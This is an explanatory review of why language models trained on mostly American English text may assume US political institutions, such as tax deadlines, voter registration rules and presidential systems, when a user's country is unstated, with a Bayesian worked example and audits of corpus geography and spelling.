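# American English in training data and the political assumptions of language models

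## National varieties of English and what a model takes for granted

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn to write from very large collections of text. Most of that text is in English, and much of the English comes from the United States. Most English speakers live elsewhere. *AI systems are built on English* (Rodriguez Louro, 2025) puts their total number at about 1.5 billion, more than four times the American population. A speaker in Lagos or Auckland has a different legislature, tax office and court system from a speaker in Ohio, and a chatbot often has to answer without knowing which of them is asking. The question is whether training on so much American text leads models to take American politics for granted when they don't know where the user lives.

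People outside the United States also ask chatbots about politics. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* reports that 32% of British chatbot users, equal to 13% of all eligible voters, used chatbots to look up information relevant to their vote around the general election of July 2024. The full paper on that survey of 2,499 adults, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), also reports that only 9% of respondents counted chatbots among their sources of political information over the previous four weeks. Use has probably grown since. Lepper (2026) reports a poll by the think tank Demos in which one voter in five had used an AI service for information on the British elections of May 2026, though that count includes the AI summaries in Google's search results.

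Most political use of chatbots is practical. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 study that sorts political conversations with chatbots by purpose, found that information seeking, writing and document processing made up 89.5% of what users wrote in these conversations. The study counts taxes, courts and state services as political, as well as parties and elections. Someone who wants help with a tax form needs an answer that applies to the right country more than a balanced opinion.

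### One language, several standards

English has no academy to rule on correct usage. *Norms, Models, and Identities*, by the linguist Braj Kachru, recounts two failed attempts to found one, by Jonathan Swift in Britain in 1712 and John Adams in the United States in 1780. Instead, dictionaries, style manuals, schoolbooks, examinations and newspapers set the standards in each country. Linguists call such a language pluricentric, meaning that it has several centres, each with its own norms. A national variety of English is the spelling, vocabulary and grammar that count as standard in one country.

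Noah Webster's *An American Dictionary of the English Language* (1828) established American spellings such as "color" and "center", most of which he did not invent. In *Mapping the Americanization of English in Space and Time*, Gonçalves, Loureiro-Porto and colleagues (2017) counted words in American and British books published between 1800 and 2010, and dated the widening gap in spelling to about the year of Webster's dictionary. Newspapers and politicians pushed the reforms further. *The Dynamics of Norm Change in the Cultural Evolution of Language* (2018) mentions President Theodore Roosevelt among these politicians.

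British conventions spread first, through the empire. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) note in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* that colonial rule fixed them in the schools, government offices, newspapers and courts of India, Nigeria, Australia and New Zealand. American conventions spread later, through American trade, media and technology. To measure how far they had spread, Gonçalves and colleagues collected English tweets with a known location from 2010 to 2016. About 31 million of these contained a term from their list of British and American pairs, such as lorry and truck. For each pair, they subtracted the British count from the American and divided by the total, which gives a score between −1 (all British) and +1 (all American). On vocabulary, Britain, Ireland and India scored on the British side, while Australia, New Zealand and South Africa had moved to the American side. The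 sample leans towards people who could afford a phone with GPS, so it represents poorer speakers less well, particularly in India.

Institutions have not drifted in the same way as vocabulary. Australians who use the American word "truck" still vote for a parliament. Some of the pairs on the list also differ in meaning. The list pairs "attorney" with "barrister" and "solicitor", which are separate professions in England, whereas the United States has a single profession of lawyer.

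The field usually groups countries into Kachru's three circles of English. In the Inner Circle, which includes the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, most people speak English as their first language. In the Outer Circle, which includes India, Nigeria, Kenya and Singapore, English arrived with colonial rule and remained a second language of government and education. In the Expanding Circle, which includes China and Egypt, people learn English as a foreign language. Kachru insisted that Outer Circle countries set norms as well as follow them. For example, the verb "prepone", meaning to bring an appointment forward, is correct in Indian English.

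The circles are a rough guide to a country's language and a less reliable guide to its system of government. Wong (2026), in *Wiktionary as a Crowdsourced Lexicon for English Dialects*, places Ireland in the Inner Circle and cites an estimate that New Zealand English shares 96% of its vocabulary with the other Inner Circle varieties. When Wong compared dictionary entries labelled by country, American and Canadian English had the largest overlap within the Inner Circle. A Canadian's question may therefore look American, though Canada's parliament follows the British pattern, and a short question from a New Zealander may contain nothing that shows which country the writer is from.

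A variety cue is a spelling or word that hints at the user's country. Such cues tend to be weak. "Labour" makes an American writer unlikely but fits a writer from Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Ireland, India or Nigeria. The spelling can also mislead, since Australians generally write "labour" but have an Australian Labor Party.

### How a model learns

A language model is trained in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, it learns to predict text. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, mostly common words and pieces of rarer ones. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure then adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and a good deal about governments as a by-product of prediction.

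Researchers can measure how well a sentence fits what a model has learned by computing the average negative log-probability per token. With natural logarithms, a token to which the model gave a probability of one half adds about 0.7 to the sum, and a token with a probability of one in a hundred adds about 4.6. The lower the average, the more probable the text is under the model.

Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given "How do I register to vote?", it may continue with a second question, as an FAQ page would. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it on example instructions and conversations, and then on judgements about which of two answers is better or safer. People write many of those examples and make many of those judgements, and they too live in particular countries, so American assumptions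 could enter at either stage.

### Presupposition and political stance

In philosophy of language, a presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted without stating it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) gives a political example: "The Prime Minister of Trinidad and Tobago stood up and wagged his finger." The sentence states that the prime minister did these two things, and it presupposes that Trinidad and Tobago has exactly one prime minister. The usual test is to deny the sentence or turn it into a question and see whether the presupposition remains. "The Prime Minister did not stand up" and "Did the Prime Minister stand up?" don't state that anyone stood, but both still presuppose that there is a prime minister.

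Philosophers disagree about what happens when a presupposition is false. Bertrand Russell held in 1905 that "The King of France is bald" is false, because part of what it asserts is that France has a king. P. F. Strawson answered in 1950 that such a sentence may be neither true nor false. On his account, one sentence presupposes another if the second has to be true for the first to be true or false. Strawson's view better fits the case of a user in Leeds whom a chatbot advises to contact "your county clerk". Leeds has no such official, so the advice is neither right nor wrong.

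Robert Stalnaker shifted the study of presupposition from sentences to speakers. In *Common Ground*, Stalnaker (2002) takes the idea of common ground from Paul Grice and describes it as the background information that participants in a conversation presume they share. Speakers presuppose what they expect to be in it. If a colleague mentions having to collect her sister, most people who didn't know she had a sister will simply assume she does, which philosophers call accommodation. The same habit can do harm when people use a chatbot. A lifelong British voter will balk at "your state's deadline", but a recent immigrant may accept it. For this reason, Wang and Suresh (2026) argue in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* that users who know least about local institutions are most at risk, though they tested models and did not observe users.

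Stalnaker's account concerns people, and whether a model has any expectations about its user is a hard question. That question can be left open, because a presupposition can be identified from the answer itself, as whatever a reader would have to accept for the answer to apply. An answer that gives 15 April as the date for filing a tax return presupposes that the reader files in the United States, even if it never mentions a country.

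Political stance is the side a model takes, or leans towards, on a disputed question. Wang and Suresh similarly separate stance from national assumptions, setting aside the opinion a model expresses to ask which country's rules it assumes. A political stance and a mistaken assumption about the country can occur separately. "Britain should abolish the House of Lords" takes a side but assumes the right country for a British user. An even-handed summary of the Democratic and Republican plans for health insurance takes no side, but is little help to a Canadian who asked how to get cover. Questions about bias usually measure only stance. In the British survey, Luettgau and colleagues found that 62% of those who had used chatbots for political information regarded them as politically neutral, but this doesn't show whether the answers fitted British institutions.

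### Institutions, categories and agenda

Political presuppositions fall into three kinds. The most obvious are about institutions, such as the assumption that the country has a president or a written constitution, or that people get health insurance through an employer. A wrong assumption about a president leads to different errors in different countries.

| Country | Kachru's circle | Head of state | Head of government | Written constitution |
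|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Inner | President | President | Yes |
| Britain | Inner | Monarch | Prime minister | No single document |
| Canada | Inner | Monarch | Prime minister | Yes, in several acts |
| Australia | Inner | Monarch | Prime minister | Yes |
| New Zealand | Inner | Monarch | Prime minister | No single document |
| Ireland | Inner | President, largely ceremonial | Taoiseach (prime minister) | Yes |
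| India | Outer | President, largely ceremonial | Prime minister | Yes |
| Nigeria | Outer | President | President | Yes |

An answer that assumes a powerful president is correct for Nigeria. It gives the wrong idea of who governs Ireland and India, but a crude check would miss the error because both countries have presidents. Assumptions about health insurance also depend on the country. Advice to think about medical cover before leaving a job makes sense in the United States, but much less in Britain, where the National Health Service treats residents whether or not they work.

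*WildSEEK* (2026), a test of how models handle requests for information, includes a check for such institutional assumptions. When a question doesn't indicate a country, an answer fails if it treats the IRS (the American tax agency) or the FDA (the American food and drug regulator) as the authority, or presents at-will employment, under which an employer can generally dismiss staff without giving a reason, as the universal rule. The answer is not penalized if it prominently labels the information as American or tells the user to check local rules. Wang and Suresh cite two reports of such errors in practice: accountants in Canada had to correct AI advice based on American tax rules, and chatbots brought foreign law into British employment disputes and missed tribunal deadlines. These anecdotes don't show how common the problem is.

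Political categories also differ between English-speaking countries. An American who calls a politician "liberal" normally means left of centre. In Canada the word also suggests the Liberal Party, which sits at the centre or a little to the left of it. In Australia the Liberal Party is the centre-right party of Robert Menzies and John Howard, so an answer that describes "liberal voters" in the American sense misleads an Australian reader. "Republican" means someone who wants to replace the monarch in Australia, and someone who wants a united Ireland in Northern Ireland. People import categories from other countries too. Luettgau and colleagues, writing mainly from a British government institute, classify chatbots' influence on British voters as "liberal" or "conservative", although the Conservatives' main opponent for most of the past century was Labour.

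The agenda, meaning the set of issues that count as partisan, is harder to check because a model can get it wrong without writing a false sentence. Gun ownership and abortion divide the two main American parties. In Britain, the handgun bans of 1997 had support from both main parties, and members of parliament customarily vote on abortion without party instructions. Other countries have disputes with no American counterpart. New Zealand's parties argue over the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between the Crown and Māori chiefs, and Nigeria's parties argue over whether the next president should come from the north or the south.

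Presupposition and stance are also hard to separate in a model's choice of which questions to treat as open. A chatbot that gives a British user equally long cases for and against private handguns may be following a rule of neutrality that suits American parties, but the user could see it as a push to reopen a settled matter. A model can be neutral only between positions that a particular public considers open to debate.

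### A neutral answer that assumes a country

Suppose a user types "How do I register to vote?" The right answer depends on the country, which the user has not named. A chatbot might reply that the user must be a citizen and at least 18 by election day, that most states accept registration online, by mail or at the motor vehicle office, and that deadlines fall up to 30 days before the election. It might add that in some states the form includes a choice of party, which determines which primary the user can vote in.

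The reply mentions no candidate and favours no party, so a Democrat or a Republican could hand it out. But it assumes a US setting throughout. The United States is the model's default country, meaning the one whose facts and laws it uses when a question names no country.

Nearly every line is wrong for a user in Britain. Local registration officers keep the electoral roll there, and the form does not ask for a party. Irish citizens and qualifying Commonwealth citizens who live in Britain may vote in its general elections, so the line about citizenship could lead an Indian student in Manchester to give up on registering. In Australia the law requires eligible citizens to enrol and to vote, so the reply makes a legal duty sound like a choice. Australian officials say "enrol" rather than "register", which is one of the few variety cues this question could contain. A Nigerian needs to register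 with the Independent National Electoral Commission and get a permanent voter card.

The chatbot could have asked which country the user meant, or said at the start that its answer covered the United States. Wang and Suresh recommend doing one or the other, though they admit that constant requests for clarification would tire people. The chatbot's reply is an invented example. Wang and Suresh's 60 test prompts cover taxes, pensions, courts and public services, but not voter registration.

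Chatbots do get voting procedure wrong, however. Demos tested five AI services on a single day before the 2026 Scottish election, and Local Government Lawyer reports that the errors included the date of the election and whether voters needed to bring identification. Such mistakes could stop someone from voting, though they do not favour a party. They could also occur without any American influence. Voters must show photo identification at British general elections but not at Scottish Parliament elections, so a model could get the Scottish rule wrong just by applying the one for general elections.

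## Three explanations of American assumptions in model answers

Researchers have proposed three explanations for why a chatbot might answer a question about voter registration as though the user lived in Ohio. The first is the corpus, the collection of text a model learns from. If most of that text is American, the model is most likely to mention American institutions. The second is post-training, in which American companies and raters decide what a good answer looks like. Other researchers doubt that models' politics are specifically American, and think they reflect the views of educated, affluent people across the West. The explanations overlap, and some researchers accept parts of more than one.

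### The corpus explanation

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) argues that a large collection of web text is not representative just because it is large. Internet access is uneven, so young people and people in developed countries write a disproportionate share of the text. Crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, are less likely to find blogs with few links to them. Developers then filter the collected pages. For GPT-3, OpenAI kept those that most resembled a reference set of Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to. The paper concludes that each step favours what it calls the "hegemonic viewpoint", the outlook of groups that are already dominant.

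However, they discuss American and British English together and write mainly about race, gender and age. Their argument explains American political assumptions only if the same steps also favour American pages over British or Nigerian ones. Researchers have to measure whether they do.

Wang and Suresh suggest that English terms such as "income tax" and "constitutional right" often appear near the names of American agencies and statutes, and that this makes a model more likely to mention those agencies when a question names no country. They call this a plausible contributor but say that their audit cannot identify the cause. In another of their examples, "labor union", the question itself points to the United States, because the spelling is American and a British writer would normally say "trade union".

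A model can have an American default and still know the rules elsewhere. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) argue that a model has probably memorized competing facts from many countries without learning which fact belongs where. Developers train it on text from everywhere without separating the text by place, and the local answers collapse into a single default. Their example is a model that gives September as the start of the school year, which is wrong for Australia, India and Japan. September is right for England, so the example shows a default but not a specifically American one. On this account, a chatbot that refers a user in Leeds to the IRS could have named HM Revenue and Customs if the user had mentioned Leeds.

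Research on political stance gives some support to the corpus explanation. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) found that models' stances closely track those in their training data, and in most cases did so before any post-training. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (2026) also treats the behaviour of early models, before extensive fine-tuning, as a baseline for the influence of training text.

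### How a majority becomes a default

Bayes' rule makes the corpus explanation more exact:

P(country | question) ∝ P(question | country) × P(country)

P(country) is the probability that a writer comes from a given country before anyone has read the question. Under the corpus explanation, it is roughly that country's share of the training text on the subject. P(question | country) is the probability that a writer from that country would put the question in those words. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Multiplying the two probabilities for each country, then dividing each product by their total, gives results that add up to 1.

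The rule describes what a good predictor of the training text would do, though no model carries out this sum explicitly. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) sets out a general theory of this kind, in which a hidden concept generates each document and the model infers the concept from the prompt. Here the hidden concept is the writer's country.

Suppose that 60% of the relevant text is American, 15% is British, and 25% comes from other countries that use British-type spelling. These shares are invented. A user asks "When do I have to pay income tax?", and writers in every country are equally likely to use those words. The question then gives no information about the country, so the probabilities stay at 60%, 15% and 25%.

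The result depends on how the system chooses a country. If it chose at random in proportion to these probabilities, about 60 users in 100 would get an American answer. If it always chose the most likely country, all 100 would, even though the majority in the text is only 60%. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) gives a more extreme example, in which a coin lands heads 51% of the time and the single most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads.

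Most chatbots fall between these two rules, depending on a setting called temperature. The system raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and lower values favour the most likely option. If one early word determines the country for the whole answer, and the 25% counts as a single option, a temperature of 0.5 raises the American share from 60% to about 81%. At 0.1, the temperature in Wang and Suresh's audit, the share exceeds 99.9%.

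Now suppose the user asks about "labour law". Assume that 2% of American writers on the subject use the spelling "labour", compared with 95% of non-American writers.

| Writer's country | Share of text | Writers who use "labour" | Product | Probability after "labour" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.012 | 3% |
| Britain | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.1425 | 36% |
| Other countries | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.2375 | 61% |

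The word "labour" cuts the probability that the text is American from 60% to about 3%. This result doesn't depend much on the invented shares. If 90% of the text were American and the rest divided in the same ratio, "labour" would still cut the probability to about 16%, and the text would more likely be British. So a large American majority in the training data cannot by itself explain why a chatbot answers a question about "labour law" with American rules. Either the model never learned what the spelling indicates, or later training taught it to ignore the spelling.

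Weaker cues change the probabilities much less. If 40% of American writers and 60% of the others use a word, its appearance could still leave a one-half probability that the writer is American, and the United States would still be the most likely single country. Even a strong cue can replace one wrong default with another. After "labour", Britain is the most likely single country, provided that no other country with that spelling supplies more text. A New Zealander who wrote "labour" would then get an answer about British employment law.

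The rule also shows why a model can predict its training text very well and still fail its users. P(country) should be each country's share of the people asking, but the model learns each country's share of the people who wrote the text. A chatbot whose users were all in Lagos would still start from the same 60%.

### The post-training explanation

Developers have much more control over post-training than over what people put online. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) lists some of the decisions they make: who gives feedback, which tasks count as relevant, and who writes the example answers. Preference tuning is the stage that uses raters' judgements. In one common method, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict how highly raters would score an answer, and then train the chatbot to earn high scores.

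Raters could easily miss American assumptions in this process. An American rater comparing two answers about tax returns has no reason to mark down the one that gives 15 April as the deadline, because that date is correct for her. Many thousands of such judgements could turn a tendency in the base model into a rule.

Little is publicly known about raters. Ryan and colleagues note that OpenAI described the raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, as mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia, and that most later collections of human preferences came without such details. GPT-4 provided the feedback for three of the four chat models they studied. American habits could therefore pass from an American company's model to another developer's without any American rater. Wang and Suresh cite Ryan and colleagues when they suggest that "U.S.-based annotators and product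 teams" narrow what models represent, but Ryan and colleagues' argument is about developers' choices in general.

Post-training also affects how a chatbot handles a question that doesn't name a country. Ryan and colleagues cite earlier research in which preference tuning made models more assertive and reduced "grounding acts", the clarifying questions and checks that speakers use to establish common ground. In the worked example, this kind of training could leave the probabilities at 60%, 15% and 25% but make the chatbot answer for the most likely country instead of asking which one the user means. The raters would not have to be American. If raters in Manila rewarded confident, direct answers, a chatbot that gave the United States a 60% probability could come to assume it every time.

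Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, report a stronger American default in tuned models than in their base versions, and suggest that tuning may favour generic answers that seem safe. Ryan and colleagues found that tuning moved models towards American opinion relative to opinion in China, Jordan and Nigeria, but not relative to opinion in Germany or Australia. They also found that one reward model's strong preferences among countries did not carry over to the chatbot trained with it. They infer that when preference tuning does not cover a subject, a model keeps what it learned about it in pretraining. If questions about foreign tax offices are rare in preference data, models could likewise keep their pretrained assumptions about institutions.

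### The Western-publics explanation

Psychologists use the acronym WEIRD for societies that are Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. People in these societies tend to be more individualistic, more trusting of strangers and less deferential to authority than most of humanity. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) argues that models have picked up this psychology from their training data, and sums this up as "WEIRD in, WEIRD out". People in other societies are less likely to be literate or to use the internet, and their writing is harder for AI companies to collect.

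Atari and colleagues agree with the corpus explanation about where the outlook comes from, since they think the training data is the most likely cause. Atari also mentioned human feedback in an interview with MacAndrew (2026), in *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?* They disagree with the corpus explanation about what a model absorbs, which in their view is an outlook that Americans share with Canadians, Britons and New Zealanders.

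Researchers at Transformer Lab, an AI company in Toronto, expected American-built models to hold American views, but found them closer to Canadian opinion on a set of questions that divide the two publics. In *The world's leading AI models may be more Canadian than American* (McIntyre, 2026), the company's co-founder Ali Asaria offers two explanations. The first is that companies train their assistants to be polite, tolerant and trusting of institutions. Rieger's *Which LLMs are secretly Canadian* quotes Transformer Lab as saying that a company doing this "may end up building a Canadian by accident". Post-training would then be the cause, but the resulting views would not be American. The second is that AI companies favour text from wealthier, highly educated Western populations, which the average Canadian resembles more than the average American does. The study did not test either explanation.

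*Why relying on university students skews global psychological research* (Hedrih, 2026) reports a study of 95 countries in which higher education, not wealth, made people culturally more similar to Western nations. If graduates write much of the online text in Nigeria and India, adding more of it to a corpus might change a model's values less than its developers hoped, though the model would still learn the names of Nigerian and Indian agencies.

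Evidence that models resemble Western publics doesn't always rule out a specifically American outlook. Atari and colleagues measure how WEIRD a country is by its cultural distance from the United States. They find that GPT's answers resemble a country's less as this distance grows, but this pattern fits a generally Western model and an American one equally well. Surveys of values also don't cover institutions, so a model could match Canadian opinion and still refer a Canadian with a tax question to the IRS.

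### What each explanation predicts

The three explanations can apply to different behaviours. The make-up of the corpus might determine which country's tax agency appears first in a model's answer, post-training might determine whether the answer includes a question about where the user lives, and the outlook of educated Western writers might shape the model's answers to a values survey. Evidence for one explanation counts against another only if both are meant to explain the same behaviour.

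Chinese-built models help test whether American raters are the source of American assumptions, because the developers and many of the raters of these models presumably work in China. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compares ten of them with ten American models on questions about values. The test is imperfect because a Chinese developer may train on the same English web pages as an American one, or on an American model's answers. An American default in a Chinese-built model would therefore weaken the rater explanation but not rule it out, since American raters could still have influenced the model through those answers.

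The table shows what to expect if each explanation were the main one.

| Test | Corpus | Post-training | Western publics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | Already favour American institutions | Little American default until tuning | Western values, with no special tie to the United States |
| Chinese-built models asked in English | American default, if the English text is similar | Weaker default, unless they learned from American models | Values close to those of American-built models |
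| Variety cues | A strong cue such as "labour" moves the answer away from the United States | Cues have less effect after tuning than before | Little change in values; no prediction about institutions |
| Survey answers | Closest to American opinion | Move towards American opinion during tuning | About as close to Canadian or British opinion as to American, and closest to graduates |

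## How much of the English training text is American

The 60% American share of the relevant text in the worked example about income tax was an assumption. Nobody knows the true figure, because web pages seldom state their author's nationality. Researchers instead look at the country of the server that holds a page, what the owners of a site write about themselves, and whether the wording is American or British. The United States ranks first on all three measures, but the size of its lead varies, and none of them measures how much of the text is about American politics.

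Most of this research deals with Common Crawl, a non-profit organization's archive of the web. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts it at more than 300 billion pages and describes it as the foundation for training most language models. The archive leaves out pages that require a login, including a lot of social media. Developers take pages from the archive, keep those that a program classifies as English, and discard those they consider low quality. According to *FineWeb2* (2025), about 40% of the documents passed the English filter for FineWeb, a large public corpus from the company Hugging Face.

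Whether the American share of a corpus is too large depends on what it is compared with. *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation* (2023) compares what models write with the number of English speakers in each of 127 countries. Americans make up less than a quarter of the world's English speakers, so a corpus in proportion to speakers would be less than 25% American. A developer might prefer to match the corpus to its chatbot's users, who could well include a larger share of Americans.

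### Where the servers are

The best-known figure comes from *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), an audit of C4, a corpus of 365 million English pages that Google researchers extracted from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. Dodge and colleagues drew 175,000 page addresses at random and used a commercial database to find the country of each server. The United States hosted 51.3% of the pages, or almost 90,000. India hosted about 3,000, which is 3.4% of the US total. The Philippines hosted 0.1% of the US total, Pakistan 0.06% and Nigeria 0.03% (fewer than 40 pages), although all four countries have tens of millions of English speakers.

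Fewer than 40 pages in 175,000 seems too low a count of Nigerian writing. Dodge and colleagues warn that many sites rent space in distant data centres, and that internet providers store copies of sites around the world, so a location lookup may find a copy instead of the original. A Lagos newspaper that rents a server in Virginia counts as American. Because so many data centres are in the United States, these errors probably raise the American share and lower Nigeria's.

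*What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) repeated the exercise on 100,000 addresses from each of five corpora, including C4 and RedPajama, a public imitation of the training data for Meta's first Llama model. Most pages in each corpus were on American servers, and most of the rest were in other English-speaking countries, so C4 was not unusual. But both audits relied on the same provider's database, so their agreement can't show that a server's country reliably indicates the author's.

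Web addresses are another possible clue. An ending such as .uk or .ng usually identifies the country, but many sites don't have one. Of the 15.6 million addresses that Mukherjee and colleagues used for training, 35.4% ended in a country code. The problem is worst for the United States, where few sites use .us and most use .com, which anyone can use. Elazar and colleagues found that .com made up 60% to 78% of the pages in their five corpora. A count of country endings would therefore miss most American text.

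### What site owners say about themselves

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) collected the pages that introduce the people behind websites, using 10.3 million English-language sites in Common Crawl snapshots from 2020 to 2023. Three quarters of the sites belonged to organizations and the rest to individuals. A program picked out the place names on each page, matched them to a gazetteer, and used the surrounding words to choose between places with the same name, such as Alexandria in Virginia and Alexandria in Egypt. It then assigned each site to the country that its page mentioned most often.

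The program found a country for 63.2% of the sites, while the endings of their addresses identified one for only 10.4%. Lucy and colleagues put the accuracy of the labels at 91%, but when they checked 200 pages by hand, only 79% of the located sites originated or were based in the country they mentioned most. A firm, for example, may name the countries it ships to more often than its own.

Most of the sites with a known location were American or British. India came third, followed by Canada, Australia, China, Germany, New Zealand, Italy and South Africa. Nigeria and Ireland were not in the top ten. Nigeria has many times more English speakers than New Zealand, so even people's descriptions of themselves on the web don't represent English speakers in proportion to their numbers.

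This method is a better guide to authorship than server location, but it counts sites rather than text, so a plumber's five-page site has the same weight as a newspaper's site with a million pages. It also leaves out every site without an introductory page, and it can't identify who wrote the individual comments or articles on a large site.

Lucy and colleagues then tested ten filters that developers had used to build training corpora. The tests are relevant to the argument in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that filtering favours dominant groups. Some filters score a page by its similarity to a reference set, as OpenAI's did for GPT-3. The rules used for Gopher remove pages that are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols. Others estimate the probability that a page is in English.

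The Gopher rules removed 26% of pages from North America, 26% from northern Europe (which includes Britain), 27% from Australia and New Zealand, 30% from southern Asia and 31% from eastern Asia. At those rates, filtering would increase the ratio of North American to southern Asian pages by about 6%, far too little to account for the gap between the United States and India. However, the study tested each filter alone, and developers normally apply several in a row.

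The language filters made larger distinctions between regions. One was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from eastern Asia as a page from northern Europe. Some of these pages mixed English with another language, and others were in English but contained many foreign names. Most of the language filters favoured pages from North America, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. FineWeb uses one of the language filters in the study, so the problem isn't limited to older corpora. But filters that treat American and British pages alike can't explain why a model would default to the United States rather than Britain.

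Filters for offensive content can also change which groups a corpus mentions. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four such filters on a 2024 crawl. Of the sentences mentioning Central Americans that at least one filter flagged, a list of sexual terms flagged 99.3%. C4's developers also used that list. The study sorted sentences by the people they mention, so it doesn't show whether the filters remove more text by writers from one country than another.

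### American and British wording

Nayeem and Rafiei measured the text itself, using 1,813 pairs of American and British variants they compiled. Of these, 1,538 differ in spelling ("color" and "colour") and 275 in vocabulary ("elevator" and "lift"). For each pair, they divided the number of times the American form appears in a corpus by the total for both forms. If "color" appears 750 times and "colour" 250 times, the American share is 75%.

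Word pairs don't capture differences in grammar and phrasing, such as "on the weekend" and "at the weekend", so Nayeem and Rafiei developed a score called DiAlign. To calculate it, a program lists every run of two to five consecutive words in a text, which gives 190 phrases for a text of 50 words. It drops phrases that contain the name of a person, place or organization, or that consist entirely of very common words, like "of the". It then looks up how often each remaining phrase occurs in Google's collections of American and British books from 1950 to 2022, and drops any phrase that doesn't appear in both.

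For each phrase g that is left, with frequency f(US) in the American books and f(UK) in the British ones, the program computes a direction and a weight:

L(g) = log₂ [ f(US) / f(UK) ]

w(g) = | f(US) − f(UK) | / [ f(US) + f(UK) ]

L is positive if the phrase is more common in American books and negative if it is more common in British ones. The weight w ranges from close to 0, for a phrase both countries use about equally, to close to 1, for a phrase almost exclusive to one. If the phrase contains a word from the list of pairs, the program multiplies its weight by 1.5. A is the sum of L × w over all the phrases that lean American, and B is the absolute value of the same sum over those that lean British. The American score is A / (A + B), and a text counts as American if its score is above one half.

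Suppose only two phrases remain. One is four times as common in American books, so L is 2, w is 0.6, and A is 1.2. The other is twice as common in British books and contains "colour", so L is −1, w is 1/3 × 1.5 = 0.5, and B is 0.5. The American score is 1.2 / 1.7, or about 71%, so the text counts as American despite the British spelling.

Nayeem and Rafiei tested DiAlign on 750 short passages of American news from HuffPost and 750 passages of English regional news from the BBC. It identified the source correctly for 93% of them, and the result was almost the same when it used only books from 2000 to 2022. Telling these passages apart is easier than telling American from British English in general, because HuffPost and the BBC also differ in style and subject. DiAlign measures subject as well as wording, because removing names still leaves phrases such as "the state legislature" or "the county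 council", which are likely to be more common in one country's books whichever variety of English the writer uses.

The American form was more common in all six pretraining corpora. For a sample of 10,000 documents from each corpus, the last column shows the share that DiAlign classed as American.

| Corpus | Text | American spelling | American vocabulary | American by DiAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
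| BookCorpus (2015) | Unpublished novels | 86.8% | 75.0% | 79.9% |
| C4 (2020) | Web pages | 75.1% | 67.0% | 73.7% |
| RefinedWeb (2023) | Web pages | 77.3% | 68.4% | 74.0% |
| Wikipedia (2024) | Encyclopedia | 72.9% | 61.4% | 72.2% |
| RedPajama (2024) | Mixed | 76.0% | 66.1% | 72.4% |
| Dolma (2024) | Mixed | 77.3% | 67.8% | 75.1% |

About 74% of C4's documents are American by wording, but only 51% of its pages are on American servers, and server location probably exaggerates the American share. If both figures are roughly right, more than a fifth of C4 has American wording but is hosted in another country. Some of that may be error in DiAlign. But Gonçalves and colleagues found Australians, New Zealanders and South Africans using mostly American vocabulary on Twitter, and a company in China or Germany that writes in English may choose American or British English.

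The word list has its own errors, in both directions. About 12% of the pairs treat "-ize" as American and "-ise" as British, although Oxford University Press and some other British publishers use "-ize". Canadians commonly write "colour" and "centre" but "organize", so one Canadian sentence can add to both totals. Nayeem and Rafiei also count most words without looking at their context. A British page about a computer program adds to the American total because the list pairs "program" with "programme", and an American page about how to lift weights adds to the British total because "lift" is counted as British. RedPajama and Dolma also contain computer code, in which British programmers have to write "color" to set the colour of a web page.

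A comparison of American and British spelling also has to count Indian, Nigerian and Irish text as one or the other, and most of it will look British. The 25% of British spellings in C4 therefore come from everyone who writes that way, so Britain's own share must be smaller, and New Zealand's could be tiny.

### Wording in post-training data

Nayeem and Rafiei also counted the word pairs in 21 public post-training datasets containing 11.6 million examples in total. Of 28.9 million occurrences, 76% were American. The share was 72% in collections of mixed tasks, 76% in most instruction data, 84% in chat data and 87% in safety-preference data, where raters judge which of two answers is safer. They found the same tilt toward American English in tokenizers, in models' predictions and in the text models write.

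The overall figure of 76% is close to the spelling figures for pretraining but was averaged differently. It weights every occurrence equally, so one dataset, OpenOrca, supplies more than a third of the total. The average across spelling pairs, which is closer to how the pretraining figures were calculated, is 89% American. This suggests that post-training text is more American in spelling than web text, though the gap may have several causes because the datasets differ so much in subject and format.

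The 87% for safety preferences comes from a single dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, which researchers at Peking University built. Databricks Dolly, which employees of an American company wrote by hand, has the lowest share of the 21 datasets, at 65%. The American wording therefore shouldn't be credited to American raters. WizardLM Evol-Instruct, which consists largely of text that a language model generated, has the highest share, at 90%, and Alpaca, also written by a model, is at 85%. Models that already produce mostly American forms may be passing them on to later models. OpenAssistant doesn't fit this pattern, since volunteers wrote its conversations and 83% of its forms are American.

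All 21 datasets are public, but the large AI companies train their assistants mainly on private data, and outsiders can't count the spellings in it.

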